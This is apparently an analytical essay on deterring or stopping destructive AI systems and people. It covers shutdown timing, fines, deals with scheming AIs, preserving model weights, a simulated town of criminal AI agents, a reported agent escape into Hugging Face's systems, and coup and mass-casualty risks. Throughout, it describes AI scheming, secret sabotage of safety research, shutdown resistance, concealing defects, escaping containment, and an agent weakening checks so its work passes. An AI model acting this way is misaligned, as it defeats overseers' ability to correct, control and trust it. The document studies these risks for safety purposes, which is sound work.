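Shutdown can still incapacitate an AI that is indifferent to its own survival, but overseers have to act faster than the AI does. Suppose they need two minutes to notice a problem, five to decide what to do and one to stop the system. They can save most of a company's records if the AI takes an hour to delete them, but if it takes three minutes, the records will be gone before the overseers decide what to do.

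Some harm continues after an AI stops. Machines it was running on a building site may keep going, and a laboratory may fill an order it placed an hour earlier. Stopping abruptly can also be dangerous. Soares and colleagues point out that an AI that suddenly stops controlling heavy machinery could endanger people nearby, while one that first dismantles everything it has started to build might need to stay on for days.

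Overseers may also hesitate to shut an AI down. Conitzer notes that people may struggle to judge whether an AI is dangerous, and may be tempted to keep it running for its benefits. A bank that would lose millions for every hour its AI was offline might want more evidence of danger before switching it off than a bank with a spare system.

Designers can give overseers more time by delaying irreversible actions. If the company held every deletion for an hour, overseers who need eight minutes to respond could still stop the AI and cancel the deletions, even if the AI had issued all its commands in the first three minutes.

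## Threats and offers made to AI systems

An overseer can threaten an AI system with penalties other than shutdown. A court could fine the system's owner, or a company could cut the system's computing budget. An overseer can also offer money or computing time to an AI that behaves well. These threats and offers can work only if the AI cares about what it would lose or gain.

### Fines as costs

*'Hard AI Crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) argues that some AI systems would respond to penalties more reliably than people do. In its example, a trading program told only to maximise profit learns to move prices by placing large orders and cancelling them before they go through. The owner neither intended this nor could have foreseen it, and the program has no moral understanding, so criminal law can blame neither of them. But the program chooses whatever it expects to earn most, so it would count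 a fine as a cost.

Suppose honest trading is worth 2 to the program and manipulation is worth 10. The authorities detect manipulation 20% of the time, and when they do, the program loses reputation worth 2. Manipulation then has an expected value of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6, so the program manipulates the market. A fine of 100 reduces the expected value to 0.2 × (−92) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4, so the program trades honestly. Any fine above 38 would be enough. If the chance of detection fell to 5%, the fine would have to exceed 158.

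The threat of a fine works because Nerantzi and Sartor assume that the designers made minimising financial losses one of the program's goals. In the attack inequality, this amounts to setting w, the weight on the program's own future, to 1. A fine would not deter a program that counts only how many people click on its recommendations. It also would not deter an AI built solely to wreck a market, which Nerantzi and Sartor mention but consider much less likely than manipulation for profit.

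Designers who can make an AI care about fines could instead make it obey the law. Nerantzi and Sartor, who advocate deterrence, agree that this is feasible, but they see advantages in having the AI weigh profit and compliance in a single calculation. This would also let it break a contract and pay damages when that is more efficient. For the most serious crimes, such as homicide, they suggest a hybrid that treats the prohibition as absolute, which would allow a designer to exclude mass killing from the calculation.

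A project at the Max Planck Institute proposes building a compliance mechanism into AI agents. Only people could be punished, either for leaving the mechanism out or for delegating carelessly. The threat therefore falls on someone who usually has something to lose. But a person who wants an AI to cause destruction will leave the mechanism out and may not fear the punishment.

### Using an AI's goals as leverage

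Most current AI agents do not choose their actions by explicitly calculating profit and loss. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that sanctions should still work on them. An agent that pursues a goal has to adapt to whatever makes that goal harder to reach. If its hardware is too slow, for example, it moves the work to another computer. A legal sanction that hinders its goal should affect its choices in the same way, whether or not the agent is conscious.

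Arbel and colleagues propose letting AIs run companies that identifiable people own and that courts can fine. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so a court that can take these away can influence what the AI does. This need for the same resources across different goals, known as instrumental convergence, is usually seen as a reason to fear AI, but here it is a reason to expect fines to work.

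The argument has the same exceptions as instrumental convergence. A fine can deter an AI that will need computing power next month, but not one that already has everything it needs for a single destructive act. Arbel and colleagues consider an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on people. They argue that courts could monitor and confiscate its assets, and that a steady lawful income would make rebellion less attractive. Confiscation can stop any AI if the court acts in time, but the income appeals only to an AI that has a use for the money.

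Arbel and colleagues compare punishing only an AI's owner to holding only Walmart liable when an employee goes on a murderous rampage. The comparison is sound for fraud or negligence, but a rampage is an awkward example because liability cannot deter an attacker who does not expect to survive.

Courts would also have to punish the right AI. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, whose misdeeds are always blamed on Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins share the same aims and don't mind which of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. Copies of an AI with a common goal are like twins with shared aims, so to deter them, a threat would have to target all the copies or the goal itself.

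### Giving an AI something to lose

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, doubts that punishment can restrain AI systems as it restrains people. Human operators know that a bad decision may damage their future, and this influences them before they act. An AI has no career or professional standing to protect, and prison can't deter it. Engineers may retrain it or switch it off after a failure, but DeBardeleben regards that as repairing a machine. The people and institutions around the AI bear the consequences.

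DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the simulation finish by loosening the accuracy requirements or dropping a check that reveals errors. A scientist tempted to do this knows that they may suffer for it later. The agent may predict just as accurately that the change will hide a mistake, but make the change anyway because its task rewards finishing.

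Making a company liable for its AI agent does not give the agent a stake in the outcome. In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions over several days. DeBardeleben points out that the agent was still pursuing the task OpenAI had given it. OpenAI had a reputation to lose, but that did not restrain the agent once containment failed.

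Developers might try to give AI systems a lasting interest in their own survival or reputation. DeBardeleben warns that such a system might resist shutdown or conceal its defects to keep its authority. For example, suppose the trading program faces the fine of 100 but can spend 1 on disguising its orders, which cuts the chance of detection from 20% to 2%. Its expected payoff from manipulation is then 0.02 × (−92) + 0.98 × 10 − 1 ≈ 7, compared with 2 from honest trading. A program that ignored fines would have no reason to pay for the disguise. A fine above 348 would deter the trading program again, until it found a better disguise.

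The two sides are partly describing different kinds of AI. Nerantzi and Sartor describe a program whose designers gave it financial goals, while DeBardeleben describes language models that mostly lack lasting preferences about themselves. On both accounts, a legal penalty cannot give the AI a stake in the outcome. Someone has to build that in, and could instead build in a refusal to do the harmful act.

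### AI models as insiders

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced AI models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. The Next Web reported that he wants an authorised person always to be able to stop a model mid-task.

An AI agent, like a pilot or a database administrator, can do harm with the access its work requires. But it has no salary or licence to lose, so its position is closer to that of an employee who has just been fired and still has access.

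The safeguards that carry over best to AI systems do not depend on what the insider wants. One is the ability to stop a model mid-task, if someone notices the problem in time. Another, recommended by DeBardeleben, is that the system proposing an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. Like two-person authorisation among people, this can fail if both parties make the same mistake or share the same goal. That may happen if the approver is a copy of the same model, so relying on it could be like letting one Akhter brother approve the other's deletions.

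### Punishment in a simulated town

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested punishment on ten AI agents in a simulated town. Once every simulated hour, each agent could move, talk, work, vote or commit a crime (punching, intimidation, theft or arson). In the second of the paper's four studies, punching or intimidating someone earned an agent "Influence", which raised its pay.

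The researchers ran the town five times under each of four sets of rules. The first had no enforcement, so crimes had no consequences. Under the next two, victims and witnesses could report a crime at the police station, and the offender was penalized if the report was proven. In one of these, reports were as likely to succeed as real crime reports in New South Wales, Australia. In the other, reports were decided using a complete record of every agent's actions. Under the fourth set of rules, software blocked the crimes outright.

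| Rules | All crimes | Crimes by one agent, Anchor | Crimes by the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 152 | 39 |
| Punishment with uncertain proof | 267 | 249 | 18 |
| Punishment with a complete record | 260 | 251 | 9 |
| Crimes blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Total crime was higher with punishment than without it, but the nine agents other than Anchor committed fewer crimes. Anchor's instructions told it to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. Punishing Anchor was therefore like threatening a would-be martyr with execution. Reporting was also risky. Under the first system of punishment, offenders committed 28 crimes against agents whose reports about them had been proven. Under the second, they committed 33, though 25 of those came from a single run.

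This was a weak test of deterrence, because agents reported only 43 of the 267 crimes under one system and 11 of the 260 under the other. The third study let them report from anywhere, and the share of crimes reported rose to about a third under both systems. Anchor still committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, which was the agent's next turn. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 when the record was complete. Every run in this study included punishment, so the results show how the two systems compare with each other but not how either compares with no punishment.

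The penalties may have been too low. An act of intimidation earned 80 points of Influence, and a proven report carried a penalty of 210. With a third of crimes reported, Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate the expected penalty at about 69 points with a complete record and 34 with uncertain proof. Both are less than the gain, so even a perfectly rational agent would have offended. Deterring such an agent would have required a penalty above about 240 points with a complete record and about 500 without one.

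But a larger penalty might not have changed Anchor's behaviour. When the researchers switched off the effects of Influence in the second study, crime fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three. This suggests that the agents were not committing crimes mainly for the points. In the fourth study, agents kept filing complaints even when it gained them nothing. In some runs, where a dishonest operator rejected every complaint against its own agents, the agents of the other two organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second.

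The drop in crime among the other nine agents is the best sign that punishment can work on some AI systems. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite *Law in Silico*, an earlier simulation in which agents committed fewer crimes when they believed the punishment was harsher. The evidence from the town is weak, however, because results varied widely between runs under identical rules. In the second study, the runs with a complete record had between 2 and 123 crimes. The agents' instructions also told them how reliably reports would be proven. Any threat depends on what the actor believes, but a language model may take such an instruction as a hint to behave well, regardless of what it expects to lose.

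All the agents used one version of the AI model Grok, which the researchers chose because an earlier Grok had produced the most violent town in a previous experiment. Each run lasted only two or three simulated days, and most of the crimes were intimidation, the mildest kind. The researchers also designed the blocking system they were testing, so they had an interest in the result, although they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

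No crimes occurred in the eight runs where the software blocked every crime (three in the first study and five in the second). The software refused 124 attempts, 109 of them by Anchor. This result follows from the design, since a blocked action cannot happen whatever the agent wants. But blocking protects only against the actions on the list. In one run of the first study, the software allowed a limited number of each crime, and the agents moved on to punching after using up their allowance of intimidation. Even with every crime blocked, agents could still have misled or insulted each other in permitted messages.

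### Paying a misaligned AI to reveal itself

If developers punish AI systems for being misaligned, a misaligned AI has a reason to hide its misalignment, but an offer can give it a reason to come forward. *Making deals with early schemers* (Redwood Research, 2025) proposes paying AI systems that are misaligned but still too weak to take over. A schemer is an AI that hides its goals and works strategically against its developers.

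The essay describes a hypothetical company that, in March 2028, relies on an AI for most of its software work. The AI wants power but knows that an attempt to seize it would fail, so it behaves well most of the time and quietly sabotages safety research. In December the company deploys a more capable successor, which eventually takes over. The company might have held the successor back if it had learned what the first AI was doing.

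Under the proposed deal, the company would donate money to a foundation set up to further the AI's interests. In return, the AI might demonstrate how it hides its reasoning, point out security flaws, reveal the signals its copies use to conspire, or stop its sabotage. It could then spend the money however it wished, as long as it did no harm. The foundation would probably invest most of the donation until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept the deal.

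An early scheming AI might accept an offer because its other prospects are poor. Redwood Research has in mind AIs that newer models will soon replace and that have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI could hope that a successor shares its goals or will reward its help. It could also try to shape the successor's training in secret, but it might fail, since its own developers worked openly and with more resources and still failed to give it the goals they wanted.

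People could make a deal with an AI that acts strategically, can understand and keep the agreement, has some trust in people, and wants something they can provide without giving up much or being horrified. The AI doesn't have to value its own survival. For example, one that cared about animal welfare might accept permanent deletion in exchange for a donation to animal charities. But people could not bargain this way with an AI that wanted only mass death.

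### What a promise is worth

Suppose an early misaligned AI values control of the whole future at 100 and has a 1% chance of getting it if it continues to work against its developers. Continuing is then worth 1 to the AI. It also leaves a 40% chance that a later AI with different goals will take over and a 59% chance that people will stay in control. If the early AI gives up its attempt and reveals what it knows, the chance of a later takeover falls to 20% and the chance that people stay in control rises to 80%.

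People promise the early AI 5% of the future's resources if they remain in control. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks there is only a 50% chance that people will keep their word, the promise is worth

0.8 × 0.5 × 5 = 2.

That is more than 1, so the AI does better by accepting. If people keep their promise, they gain too, because their expected share of the future rises from 59% to 0.8 × 95% = 76%.

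The share of the future that people must promise an AI rises quickly as the AI gets stronger. If its chance of taking over were 10% and nothing else changed, they would have to promise it more than 25%. At 40%, even a promise of the whole future would be no better for the AI than trying to take over. Promises that large are also harder to believe, so the share would have to be larger still. An AI that is easier to satisfy would accept less. If 1% of the future's resources gave it 90 of its possible 100 units of value, a promise of that 1% would be worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 90 = 36, enough to persuade an AI with a 30% chance of taking over.

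These figures ignore the delay before payment. Let w be the weight the AI gives to the time of payment. A power-seeking AI would also have to wait for most of the benefits of taking over, so w reduces the value of both options. It compares 2w for the offer with 1w for taking over, and accepts the offer at any w above zero.

An AI that wants destruction receives its whole reward at the moment it succeeds. If success is worth 100 to it and it has a 1% chance of succeeding, the attempt has an expected value of 1. Suppose people offer it something that a power-seeking AI would value at 2, and it values the offer at only a fraction w of that. The offer is then worth 2w to it, and it refuses if w is below 0.5. A nihilistic AI with w = 0 would refuse even if people offered it everything. The same promise can therefore persuade a power-seeking AI but fail to persuade a destructive one with the same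 chance of success.

### Immediate rewards and lasting influence

An AI does not discount an offer for delay if it receives the benefit immediately. If people give the AI something today that it values at 1.5, and it is 90% sure that what it receives is real, the offer is worth 1.35 to it at any value of w. Such an offer can influence an AI that cares nothing for the distant future, provided it wants something now besides destruction.

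Payments also differ in how freely the AI can use them.

| Payment | Example | Which AI might want it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, with a fixed use | A high score on its current task | One that cares mainly about the present | It offers little to an AI that wants lasting influence. |
| Immediate, with a free choice of use | A week of computing time | One that can advance its goals now | The AI may use it to prepare an attack. |
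| Delayed, with a fixed use | A future donation to a charity | One that cares about a cause | The AI has to trust people for years. |
| Delayed, with a free choice of use | Shares in the company | One that wants lasting influence | It gives power to a misaligned AI. |

An AI that wants only a high score is less likely to attempt a takeover. Offering it a reward for admitting this motive could still be worthwhile, because the admission would show that its training had failed and that the same methods might fail on a more dangerous model.

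An immediate reward works best when the AI can also do its part immediately. For example, it could show its developers a hidden phrase that makes its other copies misbehave, and they could test the phrase the same day. But an AI that promises never to attack has no further reason to keep its promise once it has the reward. If people withhold the reward for ten years, the offer won't persuade an AI that is unwilling to wait, as Redwood Research acknowledges.

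One compromise is to give the reward in instalments. An AI that cares about the next hour but not the next year could receive a little computing time every hour for as long as it behaved. This would work until the AI saw an opportunity it valued more than the instalments near enough for it to care about. Instalments might therefore prevent petty sabotage, but not a catastrophic act if the AI got a rare chance to commit one.

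### Trust on both sides

An AI has good reason to doubt an offer of payment from its developers. They control almost everything it sees and could forge emails confirming the payment. They could also erase its memory of a negotiation and start again, already knowing what it would accept. Even if the payment were real, the AI could not own the money or sue for it under current law.

The foundation is meant to help with this, since the AI would then have to trust the foundation's trustees more than the company. Redwood Research also suggests making small deals with immediate payouts, to build a record of keeping promises. It also proposes a signal that only the company can send, to mark statements in which the company promises not to lie. These measures could make safety testing harder, because developers sometimes test an AI by staging a false opportunity to misbehave, and an AI that is good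 at recognising genuine offers may also be good at recognising staged tests.

People also have reasons to doubt the AI. They can check a security flaw in an afternoon, but may need years to discover whether an AI did its best at safety research. A model that has read about payments for scheming AIs might falsely claim to be one. Redwood Research's answer is probably to pay only AIs that really are scheming and can help, which requires evidence beyond a confession.

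It is also unclear who a deal binds. An AI that agrees to a deal in one conversation will not remember it in the next, and millions of other conversations may be under way. Redwood Research suggests adding a summary of the deal to later instructions, or training the AI on documents about it, but admits it is unclear how well this would work. A company can promise its own money but has no authority to promise a share of the future, and a government might object to a private firm negotiating with a system it knows to be misaligned.

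### Keeping the weights of retired models

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of models it retires. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves, so a company that keeps them can run the model again. Arbel and colleagues quote one of Anthropic's reasons: "safety risks related to shutdown-avoidant behaviors by models". The hope is that a model will resist retirement less if its weights won't be deleted.

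Preservation can only reduce what a model loses by being retired. It does not reward good behaviour, because Anthropic keeps the weights however the model has behaved. In the earlier shutdown-button example, an agent that expected 10 from running would block the button unless shutdown was worth at least 7.75, so it would have to value being in storage more than three-quarters as much as running.

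How much storage is worth depends on what the model values:

- **The continued existence of its weights.** Preservation gives the model exactly what it wants.
- **Running again one day.** Preservation helps if the model expects someone to restart it.
- **Its current task.** Preservation helps very little. Omohundro's robot cannot play chess from a vault.
- **One particular conversation.** Arbel and colleagues doubt that the weights are the right thing to save, because each conversation may amount to a separate agent with its own goals.
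- **Permanent shutdown.** Preservation makes matters worse if the model regards every copy as part of itself, since someone could always run a stored copy again.
- **Nothing after a destructive act.** Preservation makes no difference.

The agents tested by Zhang and colleagues resisted deletion more than restriction, so some current models may have one of the first two motives. Storing a model is probably cheap, so even a modest reduction in resistance could justify the expense.

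Stored weights may also make delayed deals easier to honour. If investigators have better tools in ten years, they could examine a retired model and the records of its actions to determine whether it had kept its side of a deal. The foundation could then spend the money on the model's behalf, or pay to run it again if it wanted that.

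## Dispersing power and the risk from actors who want destruction

Ten companies with equally capable AI systems could restrain one another. If one tried to take over the country, the other nine could expose the plot and help defend the government's computers. A company with the only such system would face far less resistance. Similarly, rulers who fear coups have long divided their armed forces between rival commanders so that no single general can seize the state.

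*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which models how AI could weaken civilian control, adds that dividing power helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. For example, a government might be able to defeat a coup through its army, its police or its courts, but if all three depend on the same cloud computing provider, plotters who capture that provider disable all three.

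Dispersing power protects much less against someone who wants destruction than against someone who wants to rule. The threat of retaliation deters only people who care what happens to them afterwards. Rivals can also resist, but while a would-be ruler has to hold on to power for years, which gives them time to respond, a destroyer may need only an afternoon, and rivals cannot undo the damage. Each new holder of power is also one more person who might want destruction. As *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out, when many people have a dangerous technology, one is enough to cause devastation.

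### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

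- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

The residual can include both the nihilistic and the self-sacrificing actors described earlier. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could survive either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes mass death, the collapse of civilisation and extinction because they have different causes and leave different chances of recovery.

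Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb requires material that is very hard to make, but suppose anyone could have built one from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. Governments could not have removed all the glass and metal from the world, and even the threat of execution would not have deterred everyone. Some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, delusion, curiosity or a desire for revenge. Hundreds of people with one bomb each could have devastated civilisation, even though no single bomb would have.

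The danger depends on how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might escape. If the same effort could start a disease that killed billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question. Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) describes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such a technology is extremely unlikely ever to appear. A long history without disaster is not strong evidence for the friendly hypothesis. Nielsen imagines a planet whose sand is a metal that burns fiercely but never catches fire naturally. Its inhabitants would not know of the danger until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and then one person could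 set the whole surface alight.

### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Let p be the chance that a given holder uses a technology for mass destruction in a given year, and N the number of holders. Each holder refrains with a chance of 1 − p. If their decisions are independent, all of them refrain with a chance of (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one attacks is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

The table shows the results if p is one in a million.

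| Holders | Chance of an attack in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

A million holders would carry out one attack a year on average. The chance of at least one attack in any given year is 63% rather than 100%, because some years would have none and others several.

Bostrom uses a figure close to one in a million, but as a share of people rather than a yearly rate. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million (about 8,000 worldwide) belongs to an apocalyptic residual that nobody can deter. If the same people always made up the residual, a million randomly chosen holders of the technology would still have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, but that chance would not rise from year to year unless new people obtained the technology.

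Data on ordinary violence suggest a lower rate. The 173 attacks in the Secret Service study discussed earlier took place over five years in a population of about 325 million, which is roughly one attack a year for every ten million people. Counting only the 33 attacks in which the attacker showed signs of not expecting to survive, the rate is about one a year for every 50 million. With a million holders, the yearly chance of an attack would be about 10% at the first rate and 2% at the second. Most of these attackers did not want to destroy a city, so even the lower rate may be too high. But some people who would never bother with a small attack might carry out a huge one if it were easy.

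### Independence, a constant rate and easy success

Attackers often imitate one another, so their decisions are not independent. Suppose a million holders still produce one attack a year on average, but attacks always come in clusters of ten. There is then an average of 0.1 clusters a year, and the chance of at least one attack in a given year falls from 63% to 9.5%. This clustering reduces the danger if a single attack could kill billions, but if devastation requires hundreds of attacks, as with easy nukes, a wave of imitators makes it possible. Bostrom expects the idea of destroying a city to occur to far more people once someone has done it.

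The value of p is also uncertain, and averaging over the uncertainty changes the answer. If p is equally likely to be 0.1 in a million or 1.9 in a million, its average is still one in a million. But the chance of an attack among a million holders is 9.5% in the first case and 85% in the second, which averages 47%.

The value of p is also unlikely to stay constant. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual grows or shrinks with people's experiences, and that totalitarian rule radicalises many of the residual's members. The effect is named after a character in a Liu Cixin novel who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which jokes about destroying humanity become popular and the sincere wish to destroy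 it spreads. Both accounts are plausible, but a novel and a scenario provide no way to estimate how much p would change.

Bostrom estimates that halving the size of the residual would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Suppose the residual has 8,000 members, all of whom would attack, and that devastation requires some unknown number of attackers between one and 8,000. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number needed is more than 4,000. If the number is as likely to be between 4,000 and 8,000 as between 1 and 2, or between 2 and 4, the chance that it is more than 4,000 is log 2 ÷ log 8,000, or about 8%.

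The assumption that everyone who tries will succeed exaggerates the risk more than any other. If s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, p becomes p × s. With a million holders and s = 1%, the yearly chance of a successful attack falls from 63% to about 1%.

### What happened when people tried

Few people have ever tried to kill everyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that violent groups with such aims have had ambitions far beyond their capabilities. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, also ran the most extensive biological weapons programme yet discovered outside a government, according to Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* takes the programme's failure as a sign that killing large numbers of people with biological weapons is considerably harder than many had claimed, with serious obstacles at several stages.

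Experts have overestimated the danger before. After Aum's attack, several American public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Those deadlines had long passed without such an attack when *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited the subject, about 25 years after the cult was active.

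This record is reassuring about s but much less so about p. Bleek finds that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group that tries ten times has nearly a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. A 2011 report based on interviews with senior members, quoted in Fox News' *Study*, concluded that terrorists need time for trial and error, during which they risk being discovered, but that others are likely to find their own paths to such weapons. The evidence is also thin, since Aum's effort is one of only two known attempts of its kind by a non-state actor, and Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that a successful attack might not resemble the failures.

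AI could remove some of the obstacles that defeated Aum. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a similar group with step-by-step guidance from AI could do far more harm. It notes that some advanced models without safeguards had scored above expert level on many virology tests. Such tests measure knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker needs. Generous, Cook and Pruet, writing from or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, judged in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (November 2025) that AI did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of society. They added that this might reflect only the technology of the time. AI has improved a great deal since then, so their judgement is weaker evidence about the years ahead than it was about 2025.

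### Watching everyone

If punishment cannot deter the apocalyptic residual, governments can try to stop its members before they act. Bostrom describes an extreme version called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a device around their neck with cameras and microphones. AI software watches the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

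Surveillance of this kind passes the earlier test for payoff-dependence, but Bostrom acknowledges that it could also help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not decide whether the protection would be worth the danger, but he argues that waiting for a threat to appear could be too late, because a surveillance system would take years to build. One option is to build it in advance and leave it mostly unused, though a future government could then switch it on.

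If Ćirković is right about totalitarianism, surveillance could also produce more of the people it is meant to stop. A system that intercepted 90% of attacks would give no net protection if resentment of it made attempts ten times as common.

An actor who wants destruction can unintentionally help a ruler gain power. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe governments that adopt mass surveillance out of genuine fear after a terrorist attack, and authoritarians who then take it over. In other cases, a ruler uses the attack as an excuse, as the Nazis did with the Reichstag fire. Restrictions can also weaken defences. If a government halted research after a biological attack, scientists might lack the tools to deal with the next natural pandemic.

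### Deterrence for states and denial for everyone else

Hendrycks and colleagues propose different safeguards against states and against terrorists. Governments can use deterrence to restrain one another's intentions. Terrorists and small rogue states are less predictable, so governments should limit what these actors are able to do.

The deterrence between states is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that sees a rival racing for AI dominance could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training, launch cyberattacks on its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Because rivals would act before the project was finished, a bid for dominance would probably fail. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists and that governments mainly need to recognise and maintain it, for example by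 making clear in advance what would provoke each kind of attack.

Sabotage is deterrence by denial and, if it works, incapacitation. But denial alone may not deter an attempt. In the earlier attack inequality, suppose dominance is worth 100 to a government, sabotage cuts its chance of success to 10%, and trying means a loss of 5. Its expected gain of 10 exceeds that loss, so it tries. If rivals are also 90% likely to retaliate and inflict a loss of 20, its expected loss rises to 5 + 18 = 23 and it does not try. A leader who gave no weight to the aftermath would ignore the 18 and go ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore say that the most destabilising AI must stay in the hands of rational actors.

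Even rational governments might miscalculate. Generous and colleagues point out that nobody knows which actions involving AI other states would treat as grounds for war, and that fear of falling a few months behind could lead to strikes on data centres. Deterrence also fails if attackers expect to stay anonymous, and AI might make anonymity easier. Bostrom describes a "safe first strike", in which whoever attacks first can destroy the other side's ability to retaliate. Having a rival then gives each side a reason to attack, because waiting is more dangerous.

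To keep AI from terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and making AI companies block dangerous uses. Licensed sellers would record where every chip goes, inspectors would check, and chips could be designed to stop working in an unauthorised country. These measures don't rely on fear, but they work only against terrorists who need a recent model or many chips. Generous and colleagues doubt the rest of the plan because safeguards on models break easily, freely available models are not far behind the best, and no country controls what others release. They say they have found no satisfactory response.

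### AI-enabled coups

Rival states can restrain a country's ambitions abroad without protecting its citizens from their own government. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and some of them may refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI could remove that check. A dictator could build an army and police force of totally loyal drones and robots and use them to crush any uprising. Someone outside the government could also gain control of military AI, for instance if an insider inserted hidden instructions.

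Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. They focus on AI systems that are loyal to a leader personally, secret loyalties built into AI systems, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Restricting access to keep AI from terrorists can make such exclusive access more likely. If only one government project has the best model, terrorists can't misuse it, but nobody outside the project can match it either.

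A rough calculation shows how the two dangers pull in opposite directions. Let t be the yearly chance that a sole holder of the technology uses it to seize lasting power, and suppose that N holders reduce this chance to t/N. While both risks are small, the total is about

pN + t/N.

The total risk is lowest when the two terms are equal, which happens at N = √(t/p). If t is 1% and p is one in a million, the best number of holders is 100, and the total risk is 0.02% a year. With either one holder or ten thousand, it is about 1%. If the technology became easier to misuse and p rose a hundredfold, the best number would fall to 10. If careful vetting of holders instead cut p to one in ten million, the best number would rise to about 316, and the total risk would fall to about 0.006%.

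Nobody knows t, and it may not fall in proportion to N. A hundred holders who conspire, or who all depend on the same supplier, may offer no more protection than one. The calculation also treats tyranny and mass death as equally bad. Its most useful lesson is probably that choosing holders carefully reduces the risk from destroyers without putting power in fewer hands.

### Proposals that try to avoid both dangers

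Some safeguards might stop a destroyer without giving much power to anyone else.

| Proposal | Against a destroyer | Against a would-be ruler | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a scarce material | Denies the means | Gives the controller power over one material | Fails if the material is common |
| Control of AI chips | Denies large-scale computing | Gives the controller power over much of the economy | Some harmful uses need few chips |
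| Defensive technology | Makes attacks fail or do less harm | Can protect opponents of the ruler too | May arrive later than the attack |
| Mapping future technologies | Warns of dangers before anyone invents them | Little effect | The map could guide attackers |
| Monitoring that reports only violations | Detects preparations | Tells rulers less about everyone else | Still largely speculative |

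Controlling a scarce material has the best record. Bostrom notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that no other group is believed to have ever had one, and he partly credits international treaties. Monitoring a few kilograms of rare material intrudes on far fewer people than monitoring everyone who might want a bomb. For biology, Bostrom similarly suggests that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers would not own the machines. These companies would have the power to refuse orders, which is much less than the power to run a country.

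Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, and predict that a nation's power will come to depend on how many of these chips it has. But chips have many more ordinary uses than enriched uranium, so a government able to switch off any chip remotely could disable the computers of a newspaper or an opposition party as well as a terrorist's. Requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone switches off a chip would make this abuse harder, but would also slow the response to a real attack.

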